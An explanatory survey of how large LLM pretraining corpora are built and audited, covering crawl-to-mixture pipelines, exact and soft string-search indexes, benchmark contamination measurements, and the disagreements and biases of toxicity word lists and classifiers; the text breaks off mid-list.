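# Auditing large pretraining corpora for hazardous, harmful and low-quality content

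## What a pretraining corpus is and what it means to audit one

A pretraining corpus is the collection of documents that a language model is first trained on, before anyone tunes it for conversation or particular tasks. The model learns to predict each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Recent corpora hold trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web, and nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of them. An audit is an attempt to find out how much of a corpus is abusive, private, dangerous or low-quality, and where that material came from.

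### From web page to training text

The web pages in a pretraining corpus usually come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole archive at over 300 billion. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media. Most captures are of pages the crawler has visited before. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 479 million of that month's 2.10 billion pages had new addresses. An ordinary page, such as a bicycle repair guide on a hobby site, is therefore probably in the archive many times.

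Common Crawl stores each capture as raw HTML in a WARC file and as plain text in a WET file. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this ready-made text was full of menus and boilerplate, so they extracted the text again from the HTML with a better tool. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that models trained on re-extracted text scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of standard tests than models trained on the WET text. Different tools also extract different strings from the same page, which can change the results when someone later searches a corpus for an exact phrase.

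The next step is language identification. For FineWeb, an English corpus, Penedo and colleagues ran a small classifier over every page and kept those with an English score of at least 0.65, about 40% of the total. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) started from the other 60% to build a multilingual corpus, sorting the pages with a classifier that has 1,880 language labels. A page in a language without a label is either dropped or given another language's label.

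Rules of thumb then remove pages that look bad, typically those that come from adult sites or are very short or repetitive. C4, an early corpus, excludes every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page with a word from a "bad words" list. FineWeb has a milder punctuation rule, which removes pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. The bicycle page would pass this rule if it were an essay, but might well be removed if it were a list of parts.

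Deduplication follows, often by a method called MinHash. FineWeb's software takes every run of five consecutive words in a document and computes 112 hash values from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group. If *s* is the share of five-word runs that the two have in common, each value matches with probability *s*, so the chance that the documents count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This is about 5% for documents that share half their runs, 77% for those that share three quarters, and over 99.9% for those that share nine tenths. FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately, so a page captured in ten crawls can appear ten times. It does this because removing duplicates across all 96 crawls cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models trained on it.

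Many pipelines add a trained quality classifier, so "quality" in the resulting corpus means resemblance to the examples chosen as good. Li and colleagues used instruction-and-answer texts and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as their good examples, and random web pages as the contrast. They kept the top-scoring 10% of documents.

Finally, developers mix the web text with other sources. The mix for the first Llama model, for example, was 67% web pages and 33% Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts from the crawl to the final mix. The developers began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filtering by rules and language identification left 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced that to 9.7 billion. The final mix includes 3.15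 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those crawled.

### Raw crawl, released corpus, training mixture

People use "the training data" for any stage of this route, but the stages differ a great deal. Li and colleagues' DCLM-Pool is close to the raw crawl, with 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens of extracted but unfiltered text. DCLM-Baseline, the corpus they released for training, has 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the pool. They then added code and mathematics to make a mixture of 4.1 trillion tokens, and trained their largest model on about 2.6 trillion. An auditor who finds something in DCLM-Pool can conclude little about any model until someone checks whether the documents passed the filters.

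RedPajama-v2, another large web corpus, falls between the stages. It was published unfiltered with quality scores attached, so each user filters it into a different corpus (*RedPajama*, 2024). *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports separate results for raw Common Crawl text and for 11 released Chinese corpora.

Even the mixture only approximates what a model was trained on. The Olmo 3 developers repeated their best web pages up to seven times, and stopped training the larger model at 5.5 trillion of the mixture's 5.93 trillion tokens. For the previous generation, OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists a mixture of about 3.9 trillion tokens, 3.71 trillion of them from DCLM-Baseline. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that training made between one and one and a half passes over that mixture.

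Developers who reuse a released corpus tend to trust the work already done on it, so they inherit its flaws. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined DCLM-Baseline with an educational subset of FineWeb and left the near-duplicates between the two in place. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports similarly relying on the original creators' cleaning, with one extra filter for copyrighted material. An audit of a single popular corpus can therefore be relevant to many models.

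### The corpora that recur

| Corpus | Published | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2020 | 365 million documents, 154 billion tokens | historical |
| The Pile | 2020 | 211 million documents, 286 billion tokens | historical, taken offline |
| mC4 | 2021 | English part: 3.9 billion documents, 2.7 trillion tokens | historical |
| RedPajama v1 | 2023 | 930 million documents, 1 trillion tokens | historical |
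| RedPajama-v2 | 2023 | about 30 trillion tokens | in use |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion tokens at release | in use |
| DCLM | 2024 | pool 240 trillion tokens, baseline 3.8 trillion | in use |
| FineWeb2 | 2025 | 5 billion documents, over 1,000 languages | in use |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | about 5.85 billion image-caption pairs | historical, original withdrawn in 2023 |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion image-caption pairs | in research use |

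The sizes of C4, The Pile, mC4 and the first RedPajama come from *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which applied the same sixteen analyses to ten corpora. Token totals depend on how the tokenizer splits text. Penedo and colleagues report 172 billion tokens for C4, while Li and colleagues report 160 billion, so small differences between corpora can't be interpreted unless the same tokenizer was used for both.

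C4, made for Google's T5 model, is a filtered version of a single 2019 crawl, and mC4 is its multilingual successor. The Pile combines 22 smaller collections, including a set of pirated books called Books3. *TREX* (2026) gives the Pile's size as about 800 gigabytes of text. The Pile's successor, the Common Pile, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. The first RedPajama was an attempt to reproduce Llama's training data.

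Developers mostly use other corpora for newer work. FineWeb has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *UltraX* (2026) uses both FineWeb and RedPajama-v2 in its experiments, and *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model whose training data for 1,811 languages is based on FineWeb2. Much of the audit literature predates this shift, so many of its best-known percentages describe text that few new models train on.

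The two image-caption sets are included here because image generators and vision models are trained on them, and because audits of them found some of the most serious material. Elazar and colleagues examined the English part of LAION-5B, whose 2.3 billion captions total only 30 billion tokens.

### Audit and filter

An audit reports what a corpus contains, while a filter removes documents from it before training. People confuse the two because the same word list or classifier can be used for both, but different mistakes are acceptable in each. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology that comes close to weapons knowledge, designed to remove too much rather than too little. That is a sensible policy when there is text to spare, but the amount removed would greatly overstate how much hazardous biology the corpus held.

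An audit can lead to a filter later. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. The agent wrote a small executable rule for each defect, and a native speaker judged a sample of the documents that the rule picked out. The rules don't delete anything themselves, but anyone can run them on the next crawl as a test or use them to make a list of documents to drop.

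People audit corpora for several reasons. One is to document what they contain, because, as Elazar and colleagues complain, corpora typically come with a description of how they were made but not of what is in them. Another is to comply with the law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and in many countries merely possessing certain images is a crime.

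Filtering a corpus can also change how the finished model behaves. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered text, the models lacked the unwanted biology knowledge, and further training on up to 300 million tokens of text on that subject did not easily restore it.

Another reason to audit a corpus is that it may contain questions from the tests later used to evaluate the model. Li and colleagues removed the passages of DCLM-Baseline that overlapped with two popular tests and trained again. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on one test and from 77.9 to 78.4 on the other, so leaked questions had probably not inflated the original scores.

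All this presupposes a corpus that outsiders can open, and the developers of most leading models do not publish theirs.

### Documents, tokens and domains

A statement such as "5% of the corpus is spam" is incomplete unless it specifies the unit counted, such as documents, words or web hosts. The largest defect that Šuppa and colleagues report is a farm of machine-generated pages on two free hosting services, which makes up 5.32% of the documents in Slovak FineWeb2. Its pages average 1,011 words, against 438 for the corpus, so it accounts for 12.3% of the words. It occupies 2,851 of the 351,844 web hosts, or 0.8%. All 2,851 are subdomains of firebaseapp.com or web.app, so a count by registered domain would give only two.

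Which share to use depends on the question. Token share is closest to what a model learns from, because training proceeds token by token. Document counts suit questions about removal or about how many people's details are exposed. Host counts give some idea of how few publishers the material comes from. Token and document shares also differ for material other than spam. In the Olmo 3 mixture, academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens but about 2% of the documents.

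### Flag rate, prevalence, precision and recall

Suppose that a corpus has 100,000 documents, that 1,000 of them reveal somebody's home address, and that a detector for such documents gives these results:

| | Reveals an address | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,800 |

The prevalence is the true share of documents with the property, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. The flag rate is the share that the detector flags, here 5,000 in 100,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that have the property, here 800 of 5,000, or 16%. Recall is the share of documents with the property that the detector flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Mistaking the flag rate for the prevalence would overstate the prevalence fivefold, even though recall is high.

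The four are tied together. Flag rate times precision and prevalence times recall both give the correctly flagged share of the corpus, 0.8% in the example, so

prevalence = flag rate × precision ÷ recall.

An auditor gets the flag rate by running the detector and can estimate precision by reading some of the flagged documents. Recall is much harder to estimate because the 200 missed documents are among 95,000 unflagged ones, or one in every 475, so the auditor would have to read thousands of documents to find more than a handful.

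Published audits often report only the share of documents flagged, which depends on the detector. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to filter the text for the last stage of their training, and it flagged 9.36% of the documents. When a classifier reviewed those documents, the figure fell to 4.96%.

The formula can be only partly applied to the Slovak page farm. Šuppa and colleagues give the farm's prevalence as 5.32%, which is exact for pages hosted on those two services but is only a flag rate for defective text. The native speaker labelled 19 of the farm's pages without knowing their origin and judged 74% of them defective, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 88%. Defective pages from the farm therefore make up about 3.9% of the corpus, with a range of 2.7% to 4.7% based on that interval. The rule's recall is unknown, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much similar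 text is on other hosts.

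## Exact matches: searching trillions of tokens for a string

The simplest question about a corpus is whether it contains a particular piece of text, such as a person's name or an exam question. An exact match is a place where the corpus has the same units as the query, in the same order, with nothing missing or added. The units can be bytes, tokens or words, and the choice affects the result. A search over raw bytes distinguishes "Vaccine" from "vaccine", but a search over lowercased words does not.

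Reading the whole corpus for each query would take too long. DCLM-Baseline is 16.7 terabytes (TB) of text, so a disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes per second would need almost four hours to read it once. Software can instead read the corpus once to build an index. This can take days, but each later search then reads only a tiny part of the data.

### The inverted index

An inverted index lists, for every word, the documents that contain it and the positions where it occurs. To find the phrase "gold medal", the software fetches the lists for "gold" and "medal", keeps the documents on both, and checks whether "medal" comes directly after "gold". The software can also find documents that contain two words far apart, which helps an auditor looking for, say, a surname and a street in the same document.

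Elazar and colleagues searched with Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine of this type. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, used it on a filtered version of FineWeb2 that the Swiss project behind Apertus made for training. They indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts, about 1.5 TB in all. Indexing the 634 GB German part took nearly eight hours. The French part is smaller but took about twice as long, because they split its index into seven pieces when sixteen would have worked better.

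Searches of their main index are not strictly exact. Before indexing, the software lowercases the text, strips accents, drops common words such as "the" and cuts the remaining words down to stems, so "climate", "climates" and "climatic" all become "climat". A second, lightly processed copy of the text allows verbatim searches. Many of the French hit counts are probably minimums, because they average as many as 9,382 per search term, depending on the type of query, and Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 by default.

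### The suffix array

An inverted index can only look up the words that it was built from. A suffix array can find any sequence at all, including half a word or a run of punctuation. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in alphabetical order of the suffixes themselves. For the text `banana$`, where `$` marks the end and sorts before every letter, the array is the third column of this table:

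| Row | Suffix | Starts at position | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `$` | 6 | `a` |
| 1 | `a$` | 5 | `n` |
| 2 | `ana$` | 3 | `n` |
| 3 | `anana$` | 1 | `b` |
| 4 | `banana$` | 0 | `$` |
| 5 | `na$` | 4 | `a` |
| 6 | `nana$` | 2 | `a` |

Every occurrence of "ana" begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, here in rows 2 and 3. To count a string, the software only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it. It finds each one by binary search, repeatedly checking the middle row and keeping the half that contains the row it needs. Doubling the corpus adds one step, so each search takes only about 40 steps even with 1.4 trillion tokens.

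*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays over Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4, 5 trillion tokens in total. The arrays sort tokens rather than letters. Each token takes seven bytes, two for its identity and five for the pointer to its position. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took about 48 hours to build on one machine with 128 processors, and fills about 10 TB. Counting a string in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the string is. The older approach stored a count for every short sequence. For a corpus of this size, a table of five-token sequences alone would need 28 TB and could not be used to count anything longer. OLMoTrace, a tool that looks up passages of a model's output in its training data, is built on Infini-gram.

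### The FM-index

Most of a suffix array consists of pointers. The FM-index (Ferragina and Manzini, 2000), which is common in genetics, removes nearly all of them. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) adapted it to web text.

It relies on the last column of the table above, which reads `annb$aa` from top to bottom. This string is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of `banana$`. It has the same characters in a different order, and software can reconstruct the original from it, so there is no need to keep the text as well.

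The transform is useful for searching because copies of a letter appear in the same order in the transform as at the start of the rows. The first `n` in the transform is in row 1, before the suffix `a$`. Joining them gives `na$`, the first row that begins with `n`. The second `n` likewise corresponds to the second row that begins with `n`. To find these rows, the index must also store where each letter's rows start: row 1 for `a`, row 4 for `b` and row 5 for `n`.

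To count "ana", the software works through the query from its last letter to its first:

1. It starts with "a". The rows that begin with `a` are rows 1 to 3.
2. It extends this to "na". In rows 1 to 3 the transform has `n`, `n` and `b`, so an `n` comes before two of the three. There is no `n` higher up, so these are the first and second copies of `n`, and they correspond to rows 5 and 6.
3. It extends this to "ana". In rows 5 and 6 the transform has `a` and `a`. One other `a` is higher up, in row 0, so these are the second and third copies, and they correspond to rows 2 and 3.

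Two rows remain, so "ana" occurs twice. The software never read the original text or the list of positions. The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not on the size of the corpus.

The index still needs some pointers to locate a match in the text. Infini-gram mini keeps one in every 32 and steps backwards through the text from any row until it reaches a row with a pointer. It compresses the transform by giving common characters shorter codes, which average about 2.1 bits per character instead of eight. The transform then takes up about 26% as much space as the text, and the retained pointers bring the total to 44%.

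### Size and speed

The sizes in this table are from Xu and colleagues, who compared their index with the largest earlier one of each type. The times come from different machines and corpora, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Index | Text indexed | Size as a multiple of the text | Build time | Time to count a string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix automaton | 1.3 TB | 29 | – | – |
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | 12 TB | 6 | 2 days for 1.4 trillion tokens | under 20 ms |
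| Inverted index (Elasticsearch) | 35 TB | about 2 | 8 hours for 634 GB of German | 87 ms for a phrase in German |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 83 TB | 0.44 | 99 days for 83 TB | 0.4 s for 10 bytes in DCLM-Baseline |

A suffix automaton is a network in which every path from the starting point spells out a string that occurs in the corpus. Searching it is fast, but it takes up an enormous amount of space.

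The figures here are from the latest version of the *Infini-gram mini* paper, which adds more recent crawls. An early version reported 46 TB indexed in 50 days. The 99 days are for a single machine, and 137 machines could have done the same work in 19 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that one machine would take 1,200 days to index the whole of Common Crawl, which is about a petabyte (1,000 TB).

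The multiple of 6 for suffix arrays exaggerates the advantage of the FM-index. It applies to an array that stores a five-byte pointer for every byte of text, plus the text itself. But infini-gram stores one pointer per token, and most tokens are several bytes long. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built an infini-gram index for FineWeb-Edu, a 6.7 TB selection of educational pages from FineWeb. The index took up 9.9 TB, about 1.5 times the size of the text. By that measure, the FM-index is three or four times smaller rather than fourteen.

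The small FM-index is slower to search. On The Pile, infini-gram takes 13 milliseconds to look up a string of 100 bytes, and infini-gram mini takes 696. A query of 1,000 bytes takes infini-gram mini 25 seconds on DCLM-Baseline. Showing the text around a match is also slow, because the software has to rebuild it one character at a time. Searching for documents that contain two different strings is impractical with an FM-index, though the other indexes can do it. An auditor with a few long strings to find in a very large corpus would probably choose the FM-index, while one who expects to run thousands of queries would be better off with one of the others.

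### Benchmark contamination

Exact matching works particularly well for finding leaked test questions, known as benchmark contamination. The auditor knows the exact wording, most questions are long enough to be unique, and people who post them online tend to copy and paste.

Xu and colleagues took up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping substrings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

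η = number of substrings that occur in the corpus ÷ total number of substrings.

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. For reading-comprehension tests, the passage was checked instead of the question.

In DCLM-Baseline, about 28% of the questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, are dirty. About a third of the questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, are also dirty, as are 40% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so many of those matches may be Wikipedia articles without the test questions. Newer or less widely copied tests have lower rates. Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test published in 2025, and the programming test LiveCodeBench are at or close to zero in every corpus searched.

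The highest figure is 74.2%, for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in one Common Crawl archive from 2025. MGSM, which reuses 250 of those problems, jumped to 72.8% in the same archive. The GSM8K figure was only 0.7% in the archive before and 7.3% in the one after. Xu and colleagues trace most GSM8K matches to a Hugging Face dataset that repeats the problems with deliberately faulty solutions, to test whether models can spot errors. A few captures of that dataset would be enough to explain the jump. If they do, training data that included them would pair the right questions with wrong answers. The archives are also raw crawls that have not been filtered.

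Xu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify the text around one match for each dirty question. The correct answer appeared word for word alongside 83% of the questions in DCLM-Baseline and 58% of those in a raw crawl from January 2025. Another 30% in the raw crawl appeared without an answer. The model classified only 1% to 3% as false alarms, mostly very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is in a commonsense test but also in what looks like a language exercise. The method's precision therefore seems high, although the language model saw only a short excerpt for each question.

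Recall suffers when someone edits a question, because the score drops quickly. A question of 40 five-letter words gives 32 substrings. Replacing one word in the middle breaks nine of them, so η falls to 72% and the question counts only as suspicious. Replacing the 9th, 18th, 27th and 36th words breaks all 32, so η falls to 0% and the question counts as clean, although 90% of its words are unchanged.

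An earlier and more reassuring result comes from Elazar and colleagues, who looked for 82 test sets in The Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR, another corpus based on Common Crawl. They counted an example as contaminated if a single document contained all parts of its input, such as both sentences of a pair. Fifteen sets had at least 5% contamination in some corpus, and RedPajama contains every example from one of them, COPA, a small test of causal reasoning. The other 67 sets stayed below 5% in every corpus. They write that these 67 do not appear in the corpora, but their full results show small amounts of contamination for many of them. For example, RedPajama contains 4.3% of the examples in XSum, a summarisation test. Some of the 67, including the commonsense test WinoGrande, had no matches at all.

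Training data can also raise a benchmark score without containing any of the benchmark's questions. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on four corpora and found that models scored higher on a benchmark when word frequencies in their corpus were closer to the benchmark's. They then trained models on the DCLM documents whose vocabulary best fitted seven chosen tasks. Scores on those tasks rose as the selection became stricter, while the average on four other tasks showed no such trend. Even if an auditor found no matching sentences in a corpus like this, it could still have given the model special help with the test.

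### When the string is a stand-in

An auditor looking for test questions wants to find the string itself. In most other audits, the string stands in for something else, such as a false claim, a threat or a dangerous instruction. The search then misses text that expresses the same thing in different words, and finds text that uses the same words for another purpose.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the number of exact matches. In FineWeb-Edu, Yoneda and colleagues found 838 occurrences of "olympics gold medalist", but 95,816 of "olympic gold medalist" and 22,506 with the British spelling "medallist". Searching only for the first version would underestimate the number of mentions by a factor of more than a hundred. Looser paraphrases are a bigger problem because nobody can list them all in advance.

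Elasticsearch's fuzzy search catches misspellings by accepting words that differ from the query by one or two characters. A search for "climate" finds "cliamte", but a search for "climat" can bring up "climax". Fuzzy search is also slow. Altemir Marinas and colleagues measured an average of 3.5 seconds for fuzzy searches in German, about forty times as long as a phrase search, although they state in their abstract that all searches took less than two seconds.

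A translation usually shares no text with the original except names and numbers. The auditor has to translate the query, then deal with spelling, inflection and paraphrase again in each language. This makes exact matching seriously incomplete for a corpus with as many languages as FineWeb2.

Euphemisms cause both missed passages and false matches. A search for "kill" misses a passage about having someone "put to sleep", and searching for that phrase instead mostly returns text about parents putting children to bed and vets euthanizing animals. An exact search can easily find a new word that a community invented to get around moderators, but only if the auditor already knows the word.

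Text that warns against something often repeats it word for word. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of FineWeb-Edu for the phrase "vaccines cause autism", the top five results included one page that asserted it, another that posed the question and answered no, and a third that reported a court's finding that there was no evidence for it. A search for "halt die Fresse", rude German for "shut up", returned a translation page, a joke encyclopedia and a mug printed with the phrase. These are all correct matches, so someone still has to read the results to learn how many are misinformation or abuse. Blocklists have the same problem because they are essentially many exact searches run at once.

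### Soft matching

Soft matching tries to recover some of the missed text by accepting words that are similar to those in the query. SoftMatcha 2, the tool built by Yoneda and colleagues, represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For two phrases of the same length, with word similarities *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the tool calculates

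similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1−*c*ᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

The similarity of two phrases is that of their worst-matching pair of words, minus a small deduction for the other pairs. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" come out at 0.62. The tool also allows extra or missing words, with a penalty that is small for words that carry little information, like "the", and larger for words that carry more.

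The number of possible variants multiplies with each word. SoftMatcha 2 limits this growth by checking the corpus as it builds the variants. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then pairs these with words similar to "gold", drops every pair that is not in the corpus, and does the same for "medal". Together with two further shortcuts, this reduces the growth in lookups from a factor of 5.2 per word to 2.3. Over ten words, lookups grow by a factor of roughly 4,000 instead of 14 million.

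To test the tool on benchmark contamination, Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They used a version of the formula above with sequences of ten tokens, and again called a question dirty at 80%. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real contamination. Eighteen were near-copies, some differing only by a comma. In one case the corpus had an MMLU question about direct and alternating current as a complete sentence, with the answer at the end. The other 11 appeared in the corpus with different numbers. One MATH question asks for the larger of two numbers with sum 25 and difference 11, and the corpus has the same puzzle with 139 and 19, followed by a worked solution.

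If all 338 exact matches were also real, exact matching found 92% of the contamination that the two methods found between them. This is encouraging for exact matching on benchmarks, but it is not an estimate of recall, because both methods would miss a thorough rewrite. It is also weak evidence of how well exact matching finds claims or threats, which people have more reason to put in their own words.

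Soft matching needs more storage and search time than exact matching. The soft-matching index for FineWeb-Edu takes up 21.6 TB including the text, while infini-gram's takes up 9.9 TB without it. The soft-matching index took 54 hours to build, compared with 61 for infini-gram's on the same machine, which had a terabyte of memory. In 95% of cases, a soft search finishes within 278 milliseconds. The same tool is also faster than infini-gram for exact searches, finishing within 0.34 milliseconds compared with 11.

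Similar vectors do not guarantee similar meanings. For "olympics gold medalist", the tool ranks "olympics silver medalist", a different achievement, above "olympic gold medallist", which differs only in spelling. The tool compares text word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", or a single blunt word with a euphemism of several words. Each language has its own index and vectors, so the tool cannot find translations. A search for "vaccines cause autism" gives a perfect score even to a page that quotes the phrase to refute it.

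## Harmful text: what word lists and classifiers count

To measure how much hate speech or pornography a corpus contains, an auditor needs a rule for deciding whether each document counts, because no single search string identifies such content. That rule becomes the audit's definition of harm. A document is toxic under a word list if it contains a listed word, and under a classifier if a model trained on human-labelled examples gives it a score that passes a threshold. The classifier's definition therefore depends on how people labelled those examples, which are often tweets or forum comments rather than web pages.

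Researchers also disagree about what to look for. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) looks for "undesirable" text, roughly what a language model should not write in most situations. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) calls text harmful if it may hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination, and also counts leaving those groups out of the data as a harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. An explicit scene in a novel is probably undesirable by the first definition, but it doesn't necessarily hurt any group or promote harm.

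### The word list behind C4

C4's "bad words" filter uses a list originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped only this filter, to see what the list had removed.

C4 without the blocklist has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while C4 with it has 365 million and 156 billion. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A likely reason is that longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word, and one is enough to remove a document.

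Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents that the word list removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some documents in those clusters may still have been hateful, but the list clearly removed a lot of ordinary text.

It also removed text about minorities. Mentions of sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

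A dialect model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These labels describe the text rather than its author, and the model may misjudge web pages because it was trained on tweets. The blocklist explains only part of why African American English is so rare in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the documents, and restoring the removed ones would raise that to only about 0.11%.

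Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all, partly because the same word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the list on newer pages, from August 2024, by counting mentions of people with known biographies. Removing every sentence with a listed word eliminated 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Pornography explains some of the gap. Across the word lists and classifiers they tested, the occupation removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor".

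### Detectors that disagree

Luccioni and Viviano ran three hate-speech detectors over 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 crawl. A simple statistical model called HateSonar flagged 4.02% of the pages, a neural network called DELIMIT flagged 5.24%, and a list of hateful n-grams flagged 6.38%. The three figures are close enough to suggest that about one page in twenty contains hate speech.

However, the detectors found different kinds of pages. The n-gram list picked up racial slurs, HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The share of pages flagged by at least one detector could be from 6.4%, if the flags overlapped completely, to 15.6%, if they did not overlap. The n-gram figure also depends on how many matches a page needs to be flagged. Luccioni and Viviano required three because n-gram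 lists produce many false alarms. Requiring one would have flagged 17.78% of pages, and requiring ten would have flagged 1.16%.

Elazar and colleagues compared two methods across ten corpora. One was a classifier trained on 200,000 examples based on Wikipedia and Twitter. The other was a word taxonomy, a list of possibly offensive words sorted by whether they refer to minorities. These are some of the results:

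| Corpus | Documents flagged by classifier | Documents flagged by taxonomy | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 227 |
| mC4, English part | 6.09% | 0.15% | 397 |
| OSCAR | 9.58% | 8.97% | 423 |
| OpenWebText | 16.47% | 13.8% | 634 |
| S2ORC (academic papers) | 10.52% | 16.55% | 4,538 |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 9.56% | 17.0% | 4,582 |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 1.09% | 0.89% | 10 |

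The summary gives ranges of 1% to 16.5% for the classifier and 0.01% to 16.6% for the taxonomy, although the full results go up to 17.0%.

The two methods disagree most on C4. Its developers had already used a similar word list to remove pages, so auditing it with another word list mostly confirms that the filter worked. C4 has 47 occurrences of the taxonomy's offensive words that do not refer to minorities, while OSCAR has 236 million. The classifier still flagged more than 5% of C4 documents, some of which may be hostile text that uses no listed words.

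By the taxonomy, the academic papers are the most toxic text of all, probably mainly because they are long. The peS2o papers contain fewer possibly offensive words per token than OSCAR (one per 7,300 tokens, compared with one per 1,900), but a typical paper is about eleven times as long as a typical OSCAR page.

The classifier figures also depend on document length, because Elazar and colleagues ran the classifier on each sentence and called a document toxic if any sentence was flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand, independently each time. A harmless document of 20 sentences then has a 2% chance of being called toxic, and one of 200 sentences has an 18% chance.

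Classifiers give different results on the same sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three on sentences that mention a known person. Perspective API, an online toxicity scorer, flagged 459 sentences, Profanity Check flagged 2,155, and a FastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity Check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set at a probability of 0.8 for Perspective and Profanity Check.

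Many published toxicity figures rely on Perspective API, which will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, outside researchers will be unable to rerun those measurements or apply the same scorer to a new corpus.

Quality filters do not reliably remove harmful text either. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one to prefer text resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. It removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the toxicity detectors had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of what remained. Luccioni and Viviano earlier found something similar with a filter that scores pages by how predictable they are to a language model trained on high-quality text. Sexual pages mostly scored poorly, but DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of pages in the best-scoring third and 5.66% in the worst-scoring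 third.

### Discussing harm and promoting it

Mendu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried to fix a weakness of all these detectors, which is that they treat a page about suicide prevention much like a page that encourages suicide. They replaced the yes-or-no label with three classes. A "safe" page has nothing to do with any harm, a "topical" page discusses one neutrally, and a "toxic" page promotes it or helps people do it. They apply the classes separately to five harms:

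- hate and violence
- ideological harm, such as misinformation and conspiracy theories
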